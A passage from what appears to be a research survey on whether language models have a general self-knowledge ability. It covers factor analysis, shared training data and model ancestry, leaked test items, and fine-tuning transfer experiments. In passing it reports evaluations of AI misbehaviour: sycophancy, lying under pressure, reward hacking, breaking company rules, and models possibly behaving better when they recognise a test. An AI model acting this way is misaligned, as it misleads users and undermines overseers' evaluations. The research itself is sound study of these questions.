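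These correlations don't measure an individual model's self-knowledge. A researcher could score that by taking the gap between the model's self-description and its rated behaviour on each of the five qualities. If models with small gaps on guardedness also had small gaps on verbosity and boldness, that would be modest evidence of a general ability to describe one's own behaviour. With 25 models and such noisy ratings, only a strong relation would be detectable.

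### Several ratings from one model

Researchers can also run factor analysis within a single model, with questions as rows and kinds of self-assessment as columns. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven scales. Four scales concerned competence: confidence, ability, understanding and effort. The other three concerned feelings: how pleasant the task was, how it affected the model's self-esteem, and whether it helped the model reach its goals.

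In larger models such as GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, the ratings formed two factors, one for competence and one for feelings. Asking for one rating at a time produced similar ratings in the four models tested this way, so the pattern probably doesn't come from giving all seven ratings at once. It could still come from the training data, since people who write about a task they found easy tend to say they understood it and did well.

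When checked against the models' results, ratings of competence helped predict which attempts were right, while ratings of feelings on their own added almost no predictive power beyond confidence. The factor analysis could not reveal this difference. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best single rating raised the AUROC over confidence alone by an average of 6.7 points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, and confidence was one of the seven.

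A simple average of all seven ratings predicted correctness worse than confidence alone. The AUROC fell by about 0.12 for proprietary models on standard tasks and by about 0.07 for open ones. Treating all seven as measures of one general self-assessment would therefore have lost information about correctness. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that even the useful ratings may not involve any access to the model's own states. They could reflect signs of difficulty that any reader of the question and answer would notice.

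Five of the smaller or mid-sized models had only one factor. In the three smallest, effort rose with ability and confidence, even though success after great effort would normally suggest less ability. These models may simply have given high numbers to some attempts and low numbers to others.

Models with the same single factor could differ widely in how well their confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as resolution, the average squared difference between the share of right answers at each rating and the model's overall share. On the standard tasks, resolution was 0.040 in the reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B, the highest of all 12 models. It was 0.001 in Llama 3.2 3B and rounded to zero in the other version of Qwen 3 4B.

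## Shared training data and shared model ancestry

Models describe themselves in similar ways partly because they were trained on much of the same text about AI assistants. Many also share a base model or a developer's training recipe, and some were trained on the test questions. Each of these can distort a search for a general self-knowledge factor.

Training data can create a correlation between tests when some models have seen it and others haven't. If every model had read a web page that raised scores by 20 points on two tests, each model would stay as far above or below average as before, and the correlation wouldn't change. But suppose only half the models have read the page, because they have a later training cut-off (the date at which their training data ends). If the two scores were otherwise unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 20-point gain would double the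 variance of each score from 100 to 200 and add 100 to their covariance, making the correlation 0.5. If the page raised scores by the same amount on all four kinds of test, every correlation would be 0.5, as in the earlier example of a single self-knowledge factor.

### Answers about assistants in general

Shared text can also let a model predict its own behaviour correctly without self-knowledge. For example, a model that has read that assistants give in to insistent users may correctly predict that it would give in too. *Strangers to Themselves* tested for this with 12 model entries and nine behavioural evaluations. The entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that each counted once with reasoning and once without.

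Each evaluation covered several conditions, which in the sycophancy evaluation were exam subjects. After the model answered a question correctly, a user insisted on a different option, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned its right answer. They then asked the model to predict this rate for each subject, and correlated the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero. Other evaluations covered discrimination, lying under pressure, and breaking company rules as a customer service agent.

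Noise limits how high these correlations can go. A rate of 30% measured on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even perfect predictions would differ from the measured rates. The noise ceiling is the correlation that perfect predictions would get, which is the square root of the measured rates' reliability. A reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8. The researchers dropped combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5. They also dropped those in which the model never misbehaved, because these left nothing to predict.

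The main comparison is the generic-subject control, which uses the same question but with capable AI agents in general as the subject instead of the model itself. The table gives average correlations with the tested model's behaviour.

| Who answers, and about whom | Given only a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
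| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The best predictor, the average of the other models' measured rates, used no answers and correlated at 0.53 with the tested model's rates.

The 0.35 overstates how much better the other models did, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual predictions. If ten models' predictions each correlated at 0.25 with the target's behaviour and at 0.5 with one another, their average would correlate with that behaviour at 0.34. A fairer test compares single models. When the researchers scored each model's predictions against every model's behaviour, the predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

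The same pattern appeared when the researchers gave models a record of their own past behaviour. A model that saw its measured rates on some conditions predicted its rates on the rest at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, predicted them at 0.28. In a further experiment, models used their own records no better than they used other models' records.

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. The researchers therefore estimated the model-specific share of the reliable variation in behaviour:

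model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The measured share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam subjects and 0.10 for reward hacking (choosing an answer the model believes is wrong in order to earn more points). It was 0.62 for misuse of tools under pressure, 0.76 for discrimination and about 0.97 for breaking company rules.

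On discrimination, where there was plenty to know, questions about the model and questions about AI agents in general did equally well, at 0.26. In the customer service evaluations, the question about the model did about 0.2 better at predicting both broken rules and handoffs to a human. But both results come from the same conversations and cover only seven conditions. Other models' answers about themselves did at least about as well there, so the lead is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

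A more serious objection is that a model might answer the generic question by imagining what it would do itself. The control would then include the self-knowledge it is meant to exclude. The near-equal fit to other models' behaviour counts against this, as does an experiment on six smaller models in which the researchers rewrote the test descriptions to remove every "you" before the final question. Predictions about the model itself scored 0.37, and predictions about a generic assistant scored 0.38.

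The wording changed the answers. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. On individual questions, they answered exactly 0% about themselves while giving a generic agent a higher rate in 27% of cases, and did the reverse in 3%. A tendency to deny bad behaviour would affect many self-report tests, so differences between models in this tendency could look like a general self-knowledge factor.

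Frontier models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate than those of smaller models. On the four evaluations suitable for comparing the two groups, the frontier models' advantage was only 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which leaves room for a modest advantage. With the exact questions, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller models 0.32, and the frontier models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. The researchers ran these tests between June and August 2026, so the results don't cover the latest models.

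The published averages for the 12 entries also allow a rough check across models. Models' accuracy about themselves when given the exact questions correlates at 0.47 with their accuracy about AI agents in general, but only at 0.11 with their accuracy about themselves when given just a description. We would expect this if some models were simply better at reading test questions. With so few entries, though, the intervals are wide (−0.14 to 0.82 and −0.50 to 0.64), so the difference may be due to chance.

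A researcher looking for a general factor could subtract each model's score on the generic question from its score on the self-question. This removes knowledge about assistants in general but makes the score noisier. If both scores have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.47, their difference has a reliability of only 0.43. The subtraction works for calibration but makes no sense for "Which company trained you?", which has no generic answer.

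### Why Introspect-Bench found a self-advantage

Naphade and colleagues reached a more favourable result with Introspect-Bench, where models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. But the two studies measured different things. Most Introspect-Bench tasks concern a single prompt, such as which word the model will write third. A model may be able to work this out by simulating itself, but it can't use that method to find how often it would give in to users across a whole subject, because no single answer contains that rate. Fine-tuning in *Strangers to Themselves* also improved predictions about single prompts without improving predictions of rates.

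Introspect-Bench also used questions on which models disagree. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models gave sufficiently different answers. This is a sensible way to raise the model-specific share, but two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models tested. If a model predicts others by assuming they would choose as it does, its predictions of them will be poor on dilemmas selected for disagreement. Some of the self-advantage may come from this selection. The selection can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because the discrimination evaluation also had a high model-specific share and showed no advantage for questions about the model itself.

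Introspect-Bench had no generic-subject control, and one experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* suggests why that matters. Models were shown exam questions and asked to predict a named model's accuracy on each subject. Their predictions about other models fitted their own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21), apparently because reading the questions led them to try answering, whichever model they were asked about. The effect was small, and a related self-advantage on the same evaluation nearly vanished in the final test data.

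Like self-simulation, this gives a model access that an outsider lacks, but it doesn't require a stored description of the model's own tendencies. So both studies may be right, and models may predict their particular answers better than they know their general habits. If so, even two self-prediction scores might correlate weakly, and a general factor would need to explain both.

### Models that share ancestors

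The 12 entries in *Strangers to Themselves* come from nine sets of weights and six companies, so they are not independent. Most tables of model scores have this problem, because developers release models in families, and models in the same family tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with about 13% and 33% by chance.

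Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but accurate models also agreed more with one another, even across companies. Some of this agreement must come from wrong options that mislead models in general. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong on a Colombian law benchmark chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

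Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured correlated failure among 38 models on ten benchmarks, correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose writing had the most similar sequential patterns scored 0.167, while the most different pairs still scored 0.086. The relation held after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, so comparing two models' texts can give some warning that their results are not independent.

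Developers don't always disclose a model's ancestry, but researchers can often infer it. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrowed a method from genetics, treating each prompt as a gene and the possible next tokens as its variants. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree from models' outputs without using release dates. The tree generally matched known lineages, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) gave 94 models tasks with one-word answers, such as naming a poet or a sound. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. A cautious researcher would put them in the same family, although the match doesn't prove that one comes from the other.

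Parikh also checked 96 services that offered open models and found one that supplied Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. Two rows of a table could therefore describe the same model under different names. Asking each model a few dozen one-word questions would be an easy precaution.

Companies can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Desai and colleagues suggest that this may be why leading models usually mistake texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's, much as they mistake Kimi K3's for Claude's. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that named the wrong developer as their own mostly claimed to come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But such mistakes don't prove distillation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that even a version of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were easier to convince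 that they were Claude than that they were other models.

Distillation could create a correlation between situational knowledge and self-recognition. A model that copied Claude closely might say that Anthropic made it and also fail to tell its own writing from Claude's, so it would do badly on both. A table that included several such models would show a positive correlation between the two scores, even if the abilities had nothing else in common.

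### The effective number of models

Relatives reduce the evidence in a table, as in the earlier example where a hundred variants counted as only 15 models. To see why, suppose two scores are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is the average, over all models, of one score multiplied by the other. If relatives' results correlate at a on the first test and at b on the second, their products correlate at ab, so each relative partly repeats evidence that another has already supplied. For n models in families of m, the effective number of models is roughly

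n / (1 + (m − 1)ab)

If twenty models come in families of four, and the within-family correlations of the two scores, a and b, are both 0.6, the sample is equivalent to 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.36), or about ten, independent models. The smallest correlation that a researcher could distinguish from zero then rises from 0.44 to about 0.64. If a and b were 0.9, the same twenty models would be equivalent to about six. If only one of the scores were correlated within families, ab would be zero and the sample would still count as twenty.

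The formula assumes families of equal size that don't resemble one another, and it is most accurate when the true correlation is near zero. For families of unequal size, the average number of relatives per model replaces m − 1. The ten models in Introspect-Bench include three from Google and three from OpenAI. Two others are also related, because Nous Research built Hermes 4 405B on a Llama model from Meta. The average is therefore 1.4 relatives, and the ten models would count as about seven independent ones if a and b were 0.6. The interval for the correlation of 0.56 between the word and decision tasks would then widen from [−0.11, 0.88] to [−0.37, 0.93].

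Researchers have applied a similar formula to panels of AI judges and found much lower results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about how sentences relate in meaning. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that 16 judges from five families were worth about 4.7 independent votes.

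The correlation between judges' errors does not show that nine models provide only two useful rows for a factor analysis, because it arises partly from questions that are hard for every model. Hard questions lower all the models' scores together, and this shared effect, like knowledge that every model has, does not affect correlations across models. The number of useful rows depends on whether related models differ from the average of all models in the same direction. No known study has estimated a and b for self-knowledge scores, so 0.6 is only an illustration.

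A leave-one-family-out check recalculates the result after removing each model family in turn. The correlation between the word and decision tasks is 0.56 with all families included. It rises to 0.82 without the Google models, falls to 0.50 without the OpenAI models, and falls to zero without the two Llama-based models. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest score on both tasks and Hermes the lowest, so these two did not create the correlation by resembling each other. But a correlation that depends entirely on one family is poor evidence of a factor that all models share.

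Removing models also removes data, which can make a real result disappear. To account for this, Ali (2026) compared two kinds of removal in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. Ali tested 24 models on 500 exam questions and looked for factors other than overall skill that explained which questions they got right. The largest factor reflected a preference for certain answer letters and depended heavily on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which chose "A" 81% of the time.

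To reduce this effect, Ali rotated the options and counted a question as right only if the model got it right in every rotation. A slight excess remained, just past the usual threshold for significance. The sample included four groups of near-duplicates, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. There were 24 ways to keep one model from each group, each of which removed five models, and the excess disappeared in all of them. It never disappeared in 24 trials that removed five other models at random. So the excess was related to the near-duplicates, not just to the size of the sample. A researcher who found a self-knowledge factor could run the same comparison.

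Researchers can also look for a correlation between calibration and situational knowledge within model families, by subtracting each family's average from its members' scores and correlating what is left. This removes the effect of anything a developer does to all its models, such as rewarding cautious answers or training them on documents about themselves. If the correlation exists only between families, developers' policies may explain it. A shared ability becomes more plausible if the correlation also appears within families, but researchers still have to control for capability, because larger models in a family are usually more capable.

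Within-family analysis needs a lot of data. With 20 models in five families, subtracting the family averages leaves only 15 independent differences. It also makes the scores less reliable. If a score has a reliability of 0.8 and families account for 60% of its variance, the remaining 40% is half real variance and half noise, so the reliability falls to 0.5.

Linguists have the same difficulty, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. In one example from *Computational Typology* (2025), the estimated correlation between two features within language families was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. With the current number of model families, a within-family estimate for self-knowledge would probably be about as imprecise.

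### Leaked test items

Test questions can end up in training data, especially after researchers publish them. This affects tests of situational knowledge more than tests of self-prediction. A model can memorise the answer to a situational knowledge item, such as whether it needs three meals a day, but the right answer to a new self-prediction item depends on the model's own behaviour, so it can't be memorised in the same way.

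Leaks can also improve a calibration score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with equal confidence and gets 60% right, so its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose 20 of the questions leaked, and the model gets them all right with higher confidence. If it still gets 60% of the other 80 right, its AUROC rises to 0.65. Its confidence does separate right answers from wrong ones better on this test, but the improvement wouldn't carry over to new questions.

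If the same models were also trained on leaked situational knowledge items, their calibration and situational knowledge scores will correlate. Different benchmarks can also contain the same leaked items. *AwarenessBench* shares several kinds of item with the Situational Awareness Dataset, so agreement between the two may partly reflect which models were trained on those items.

Leaked test data is a less likely explanation for the poor self-predictions in *Strangers to Themselves*, because all nine evaluations were public, which should have made it easier for models to say what they would do. A bigger worry is that a model may recognise a public test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The paper's controls couldn't detect this, and several frontier models misbehaved so rarely in the longer evaluations that there was nothing to predict.

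The most direct remedy is to use material published after every tested model's training cut-off. Desai and colleagues did this when they tested whether models could tell human from AI writing. Accuracy on 200 new stories was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction, so memorised texts can't explain much of the result. They also checked whether models relied on dates, since a text from before 2022 is unlikely to come from a language model. When they changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, three leading models changed at most four verdicts of each kind, no more than when asked again. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts about who had the ideas. Changing dates would also help in a test of situational knowledge, where a date might reveal whether a conversation is a test or ordinary use.

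Using new questions doesn't remove every difference in exposure. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the writer for 92% of stories by people it said it knew well, but for fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know at all. Models may likewise do better on new questions about themselves if their training data contained more text about them. A researcher could ask each model how much it knows about its own name and control for the answer. But that rating is a kind of self-knowledge, so controlling for it might remove part of the ability being measured.

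Model-generated test items take less work to produce, but they reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote them. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the dilemmas in Introspect-Bench, helped select them, and was also one of the models tested. Using a generator that isn't among the tested models would avoid giving one family an advantage. The other three tasks used prompts from a public dataset, so models may have seen them before.

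Researchers also hold back some items while choosing their methods, to avoid picking ones that happen to work best on a particular set of questions. *Strangers to Themselves* used one part of the data to choose methods and write down predictions, then ran the final test on the rest. In the first part, models seemed to predict their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour on two evaluations, by 0.21 for misuse of tools and 0.17 for exam accuracy. In the final test, these advantages were −0.11 and 0.03. A search for a general factor involves many more choices, such as which scores to include and how many factors to keep, so it needs held-out data at least as much.

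Removing leaked items doesn't make models independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. On the 414 questions left after removing those whose answers might have leaked, the correlation was 0.78.

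## Training one kind of self-knowledge and testing the others

Self-knowledge scores can correlate across models because of capability, answering habits or shared ancestry. A training experiment avoids much of this problem because it compares a model with itself. Researchers measure several self-knowledge scores, train the model on one kind of self-knowledge, and measure all the scores again. The model's ancestry stays the same, and researchers can check whether its capability has changed. If one ability underlies all four kinds of score, improving it through one kind should raise the others too.

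The one-factor model, in which score j is λ_j f + e_j, predicts how much the other scores should rise. Suppose every loading is 0.71, and training raises self-prediction by one standard deviation entirely through the factor f. Then f has risen by 1/0.71, or 1.41, and each of the other scores should rise by 0.71 × 1.41, also one standard deviation. But training might act mostly on e, the part specific to self-prediction. If only a tenth of the gain came through f, the other scores would rise by 0.1 standard deviations, too little for most experiments to detect. A failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence against a factor. Similarly, memorising a list of rare words will improve a pupil's vocabulary score but not their arithmetic, whether or not general intelligence exists.

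Scores can rise after training without any improvement in self-knowledge, for two reasons. First, the model may have learned only a format. A model that learns to answer with a percentage instead of "very likely" could improve on every test that asks for a percentage. Training another copy in the same format, but with wrong answers, would help to detect this. Second, training may change the behaviour that the model is predicting. If a model learns to say that it prefers even numbers and then starts choosing them more often, its prediction becomes more accurate because its behaviour changed. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training.

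No study found so far trains a model on one of the four kinds and then tests it on the other three. Most test for transfer within a kind, for example from confidence about trivia to confidence about law. Such transfer could occur even if the four kinds had nothing in common.

### Single answers and general tendencies

*Strangers to Themselves* reports an experiment on whether training models to predict their own single answers also makes them better at predicting their general tendencies, such as how often they give in to users on different exam subjects. Following Binder and colleagues' design, the researchers trained a model from each of four families on 30,000 forecasts about single answers, such as what the second word of its next response would be. The table gives accuracy for single answers and average correlations for tendencies, before and after training.

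| Model | Single answers | Tendencies, given a description | Tendencies, given the exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

Accuracy on single answers rose by 21 percentage points on average, while the two correlations changed by an average of 0.01 and −0.02. Some of this improvement in accuracy may be due to format. Before training, Qwen scored below the 42.6% it would have gotten by always giving the most common answer. But after training, all four models scored far above that baseline.

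The researchers also trained models directly on tendencies, by showing them example questions about behaviour and views and training them to state how often they would answer yes to similar questions. They tested whether models could predict their own acquiescence, meaning how much more often they endorse a behaviour when endorsing it means answering yes than when it means answering no. On 40 categories left out of training, the correlation between predicted and measured acquiescence rose from 0.46 to 0.93 in Llama, from 0.76 to 0.95 in Gemma, from 0.76 to 0.85 in Qwen2.5 72B and from −0.17 to 0.72 in DeepSeek.

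The training also changed the models' behaviour. Qwen's new predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards, so they partly described its old behaviour. The researchers give Llama as their example of this, but the published figures for Llama show the opposite. Its new predictions correlated at 0.74 with its behaviour before training and 0.93 with its behaviour afterwards. Training may have moved Llama's behaviour towards its predictions.

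Little of the improvement carried over to the study's main evaluations. When the models were shown the exact questions, the average correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.34 in Llama, from 0.25 to 0.21 in Qwen and from 0.40 to 0.35 in DeepSeek, but rose from 0.20 to 0.48 in Gemma. The researchers describe Gemma's gain as confined to misuse of tools, but their figures show increases on all four evaluations, including 0.14 for sycophancy and 0.23 for exam accuracy. Part of the gain may have come from Gemma becoming more typical, since other models' average behaviour also predicted Gemma's behaviour on discrimination better after the training. Still, Gemma may be a case of broader transfer.

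The researchers offer a hypothesis for why the two kinds of self-prediction respond differently to training. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about its next response, so training would only have to connect that information to the report. A rate across many situations isn't present in the activity for any one prompt, so training could only store an association between a type of question and a number, which wouldn't generalise. One test they propose is to ask a model about each question separately, average its predictions, and check whether the average is more accurate than the model's answer when asked for the overall rate.

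If they are right, fine-tuning on single answers mostly improves self-simulation, which belongs in e. The experiment is then only weak evidence on whether a general factor exists, but it shows that researchers can't substitute one self-prediction score for the other.

### Reports of internal states

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Jonas Geiping trained models to report facts about their own processing that don't appear in the text. The main example uses mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The model has to report, for instance, which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat".

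The main model has 8 billion parameters and 32 experts per layer, so random guessing would be right 3% of the time. Always naming the usual expert for that word and layer would be right 19% of the time. After training on this one question, the model answered correctly about 70% of the time, including in ordinary conversation. It did much worse on some other questions, such as what share of the routing weight the leading expert received.

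Training changes a model's routing, so Geiping computed each correct answer from the same pass through the model that was used for the training step. If the answers had described an older version, the model could have improved only by guessing from context. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that ordinary fine-tuning on self-reports teaches such shortcuts, with reports coming to rely on signals that correlate with the internal value but don't depend on it. When the researchers altered the values and trained the model to report the altered ones, the reports became more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

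Reports about routing aren't one of the four kinds of self-knowledge, but a general ability to monitor one's own processing should presumably help with them. Geiping trained four versions of the model: one on routing, one on its predictions of the next token, one on the predictions it would make from earlier layers, and one on all three. One of the later tests, following Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), was whether the model could detect injected concepts. The experimenter adds the pattern of activity for a concept, such as bread, to the model's internal activity and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. A false alarm is when the model says it notices one but the experimenter has added nothing.

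| Test | Before | Routing | Next token | Earlier layers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational knowledge (SAD), % right | 42.4 | 41.5 | 40.8 | 40.7 | 41.2 |
| Self-prediction, % right | 41.3 | 39.6 | 38.4 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Trivia, % right | 68.5 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Calibration error (ECE × 100) on trivia | 19.9 | 23.0 | 18.1 | 65.0 | 19.7 |
| AUROC × 100 on trivia | 78.2 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
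| Injected concepts detected, % | 0.0 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| False alarms, % | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Most scores hardly changed, and most of the larger changes were declines. Situational knowledge and self-prediction fell by about 1 to 3 points in every version. The version trained on earlier layers lost 30 points of trivia accuracy, so its poor calibration is probably due to general damage to the model.

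The next-token version is the most interesting for calibration. It learned to report the entropy of its own predictions and was right 54% of the time, compared with 22% for always giving the usual answer. Yet its confidence distinguished right from wrong trivia answers slightly less well than before training. One would expect a general monitoring ability to use both uncertainty about the next token and uncertainty about an answer, even though they are different.

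After the first of two training stages, this version's AUROC had risen to 84.1, but its trivia accuracy had fallen to 48.9%. The AUROC may therefore have risen only because many of the model's new mistakes were easy to notice.

The same version detected 20.6% of injected concepts, up from none, but it had also become more likely to say yes in general, and claimed to notice a thought in 34.9% of trials without an injection. The version trained on everything had a detection rate slightly above its false alarm rate, at 11.5% compared with 8.0%.

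These results are evidence against easy transfer between kinds of self-knowledge, but the experiment may have understated how much transfer is possible. Geiping ran the full set of tests on only one small model, and the training penalised changes to the model's ordinary answers. That penalty protects the model's capabilities, but it may also have prevented the new skill from affecting anything else.

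### Cases of successful transfer

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment described earlier, GPT-4o made choices on behalf of 100 fictional agents, each with its own type of decision and its own random weights. The researchers then trained the model to report the weights correctly for half of the agents and tested it on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 in GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 in GPT-4o mini.

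The improvement extended to preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new agents, the models had to rely on their existing ideas about what each character would want. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model.

Both gains could come partly from learning the report format. Each report is a set of weights from −100 to 100, and a model that already had the information might have learned to use this scale more consistently. For the new agents, the models may also have learned to turn common-sense guesses, such as what Jean Valjean would look for in a breakfast cereal, into better numbers. The untrained models' reports were almost unrelated to the random weights, which rules out common sense as a source of the gain on those weights, but the researchers report no similar check, such as a generic-subject control, for the new agents.

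Even if the gains are entirely real, they are limited to one kind of self-knowledge. In every test, models reported how much weight they gave each of five attributes when choosing between two options. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other internal processes or establish that the models introspect.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports transfer between two tasks with injected concepts. In the first, a model sees ten sentences and has to say which one has an injected concept. In the second, it sees two sentences with injections of different strengths and has to pick the one with the stronger injection. The researchers trained models only on the first task. Llama 1B's average accuracy on that task rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%.

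On the second task, which was not used in training, the same model's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2% in the version that transferred best. Chance is 50%, so accuracy went from well below chance to about chance. Each pair of sentences appeared twice with the strengths swapped, so always choosing the first sentence would have scored 50%. The untrained model must therefore have tended to choose the weaker injection. Training removed that tendency but left accuracy at about chance on average.

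There is some evidence of more than that, because at the best combination of layer and strengths the trained model was always right, while the untrained one never got above 49.9%. But the researchers chose that combination after seeing the results. Larger models showed little transfer in the version that did best on the first task. Llama 3B rose from 41.6% to 42.5% on the second task, and Llama 8B from 44.1% to 48.1%, although both had improved on the first.

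The researchers used these two tasks because yes-or-no questions about injections proved unreliable in small models. An injection made Llama 8B lean towards yes as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater as when it was asked about the injection. Across 40 settings, the shifts on the two questions correlated at 0.999. The same bias could have inflated the detection rates in Geiping's small model.

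### Calibration on new subjects and new tasks

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, ran a cleaner test of transfer between tasks. In one task, the model answers a question and states its confidence as a number. In the other, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. To create the training data, the researchers asked the model each question several times and treated agreement among its answers as a sign of confidence. For the first task, they converted each level of agreement into the model's usual accuracy at that level.

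They trained GPT-4.1 mini on either task or both, then tested it on common misconceptions, medicine and law, none of which had appeared in training. The table's first column gives the average change in the AUROC of stated confidence. The second gives the average change in the share of question pairs in which the model picked the question where its sampled answers agreed more.

| Training | Stated confidence | Comparing two questions |
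|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence only | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Comparison only | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| Both | +0.08 | +0.13 |

Training on each task improved that task on new subjects but did not improve the other task. The estimates are precise enough to rule out much transfer. The interval for the effect of comparison training on stated confidence runs from −0.04 to 0.01, well below the gain of 0.05 from direct training. Greater capability doesn't explain the direct gains, since training on stated confidence barely changed accuracy on questions from the training subjects.

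Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two distinct routines instead of two ways of expressing one uncertainty signal. Alternatively, both routines may use the same signal, and each kind of training taught the model only how to turn it into one sort of answer. The larger gains from joint training fit that reading, but Llama 3.1 70B didn't show the same pattern. Joint training improved its stated confidence but left it worse at comparisons than comparison training alone, with a score of 0.66 compared with 0.69.

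So it is somewhat doubtful that a single factor explains even calibration, although the two tasks are much more alike than calibration and self-recognition are.

Transfer to new subjects is easier to find. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on mathematics alone also improved a model's calibration on obscure factual questions, most of which it got wrong. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. On topics left out of training, the correlation of these predictions with the actual probabilities averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence.

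But the predictions often tracked something else, which the researchers call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's answer and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all options equally often. A model that gives 97% probability to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 but only a 1% chance of being right.

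Trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones. For example, on medical topics left out of training, the confidence of Qwen3.5 9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its chances on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. The models learned to track consistency early in training. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions close to the training data.

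A model's consistency is a fact about its own behaviour, so predicting it is close to self-prediction. This may link two of the four kinds of self-knowledge. Yax and colleagues didn't test this link, and their trained models couldn't have taken an ordinary self-prediction test because they could no longer answer questions.

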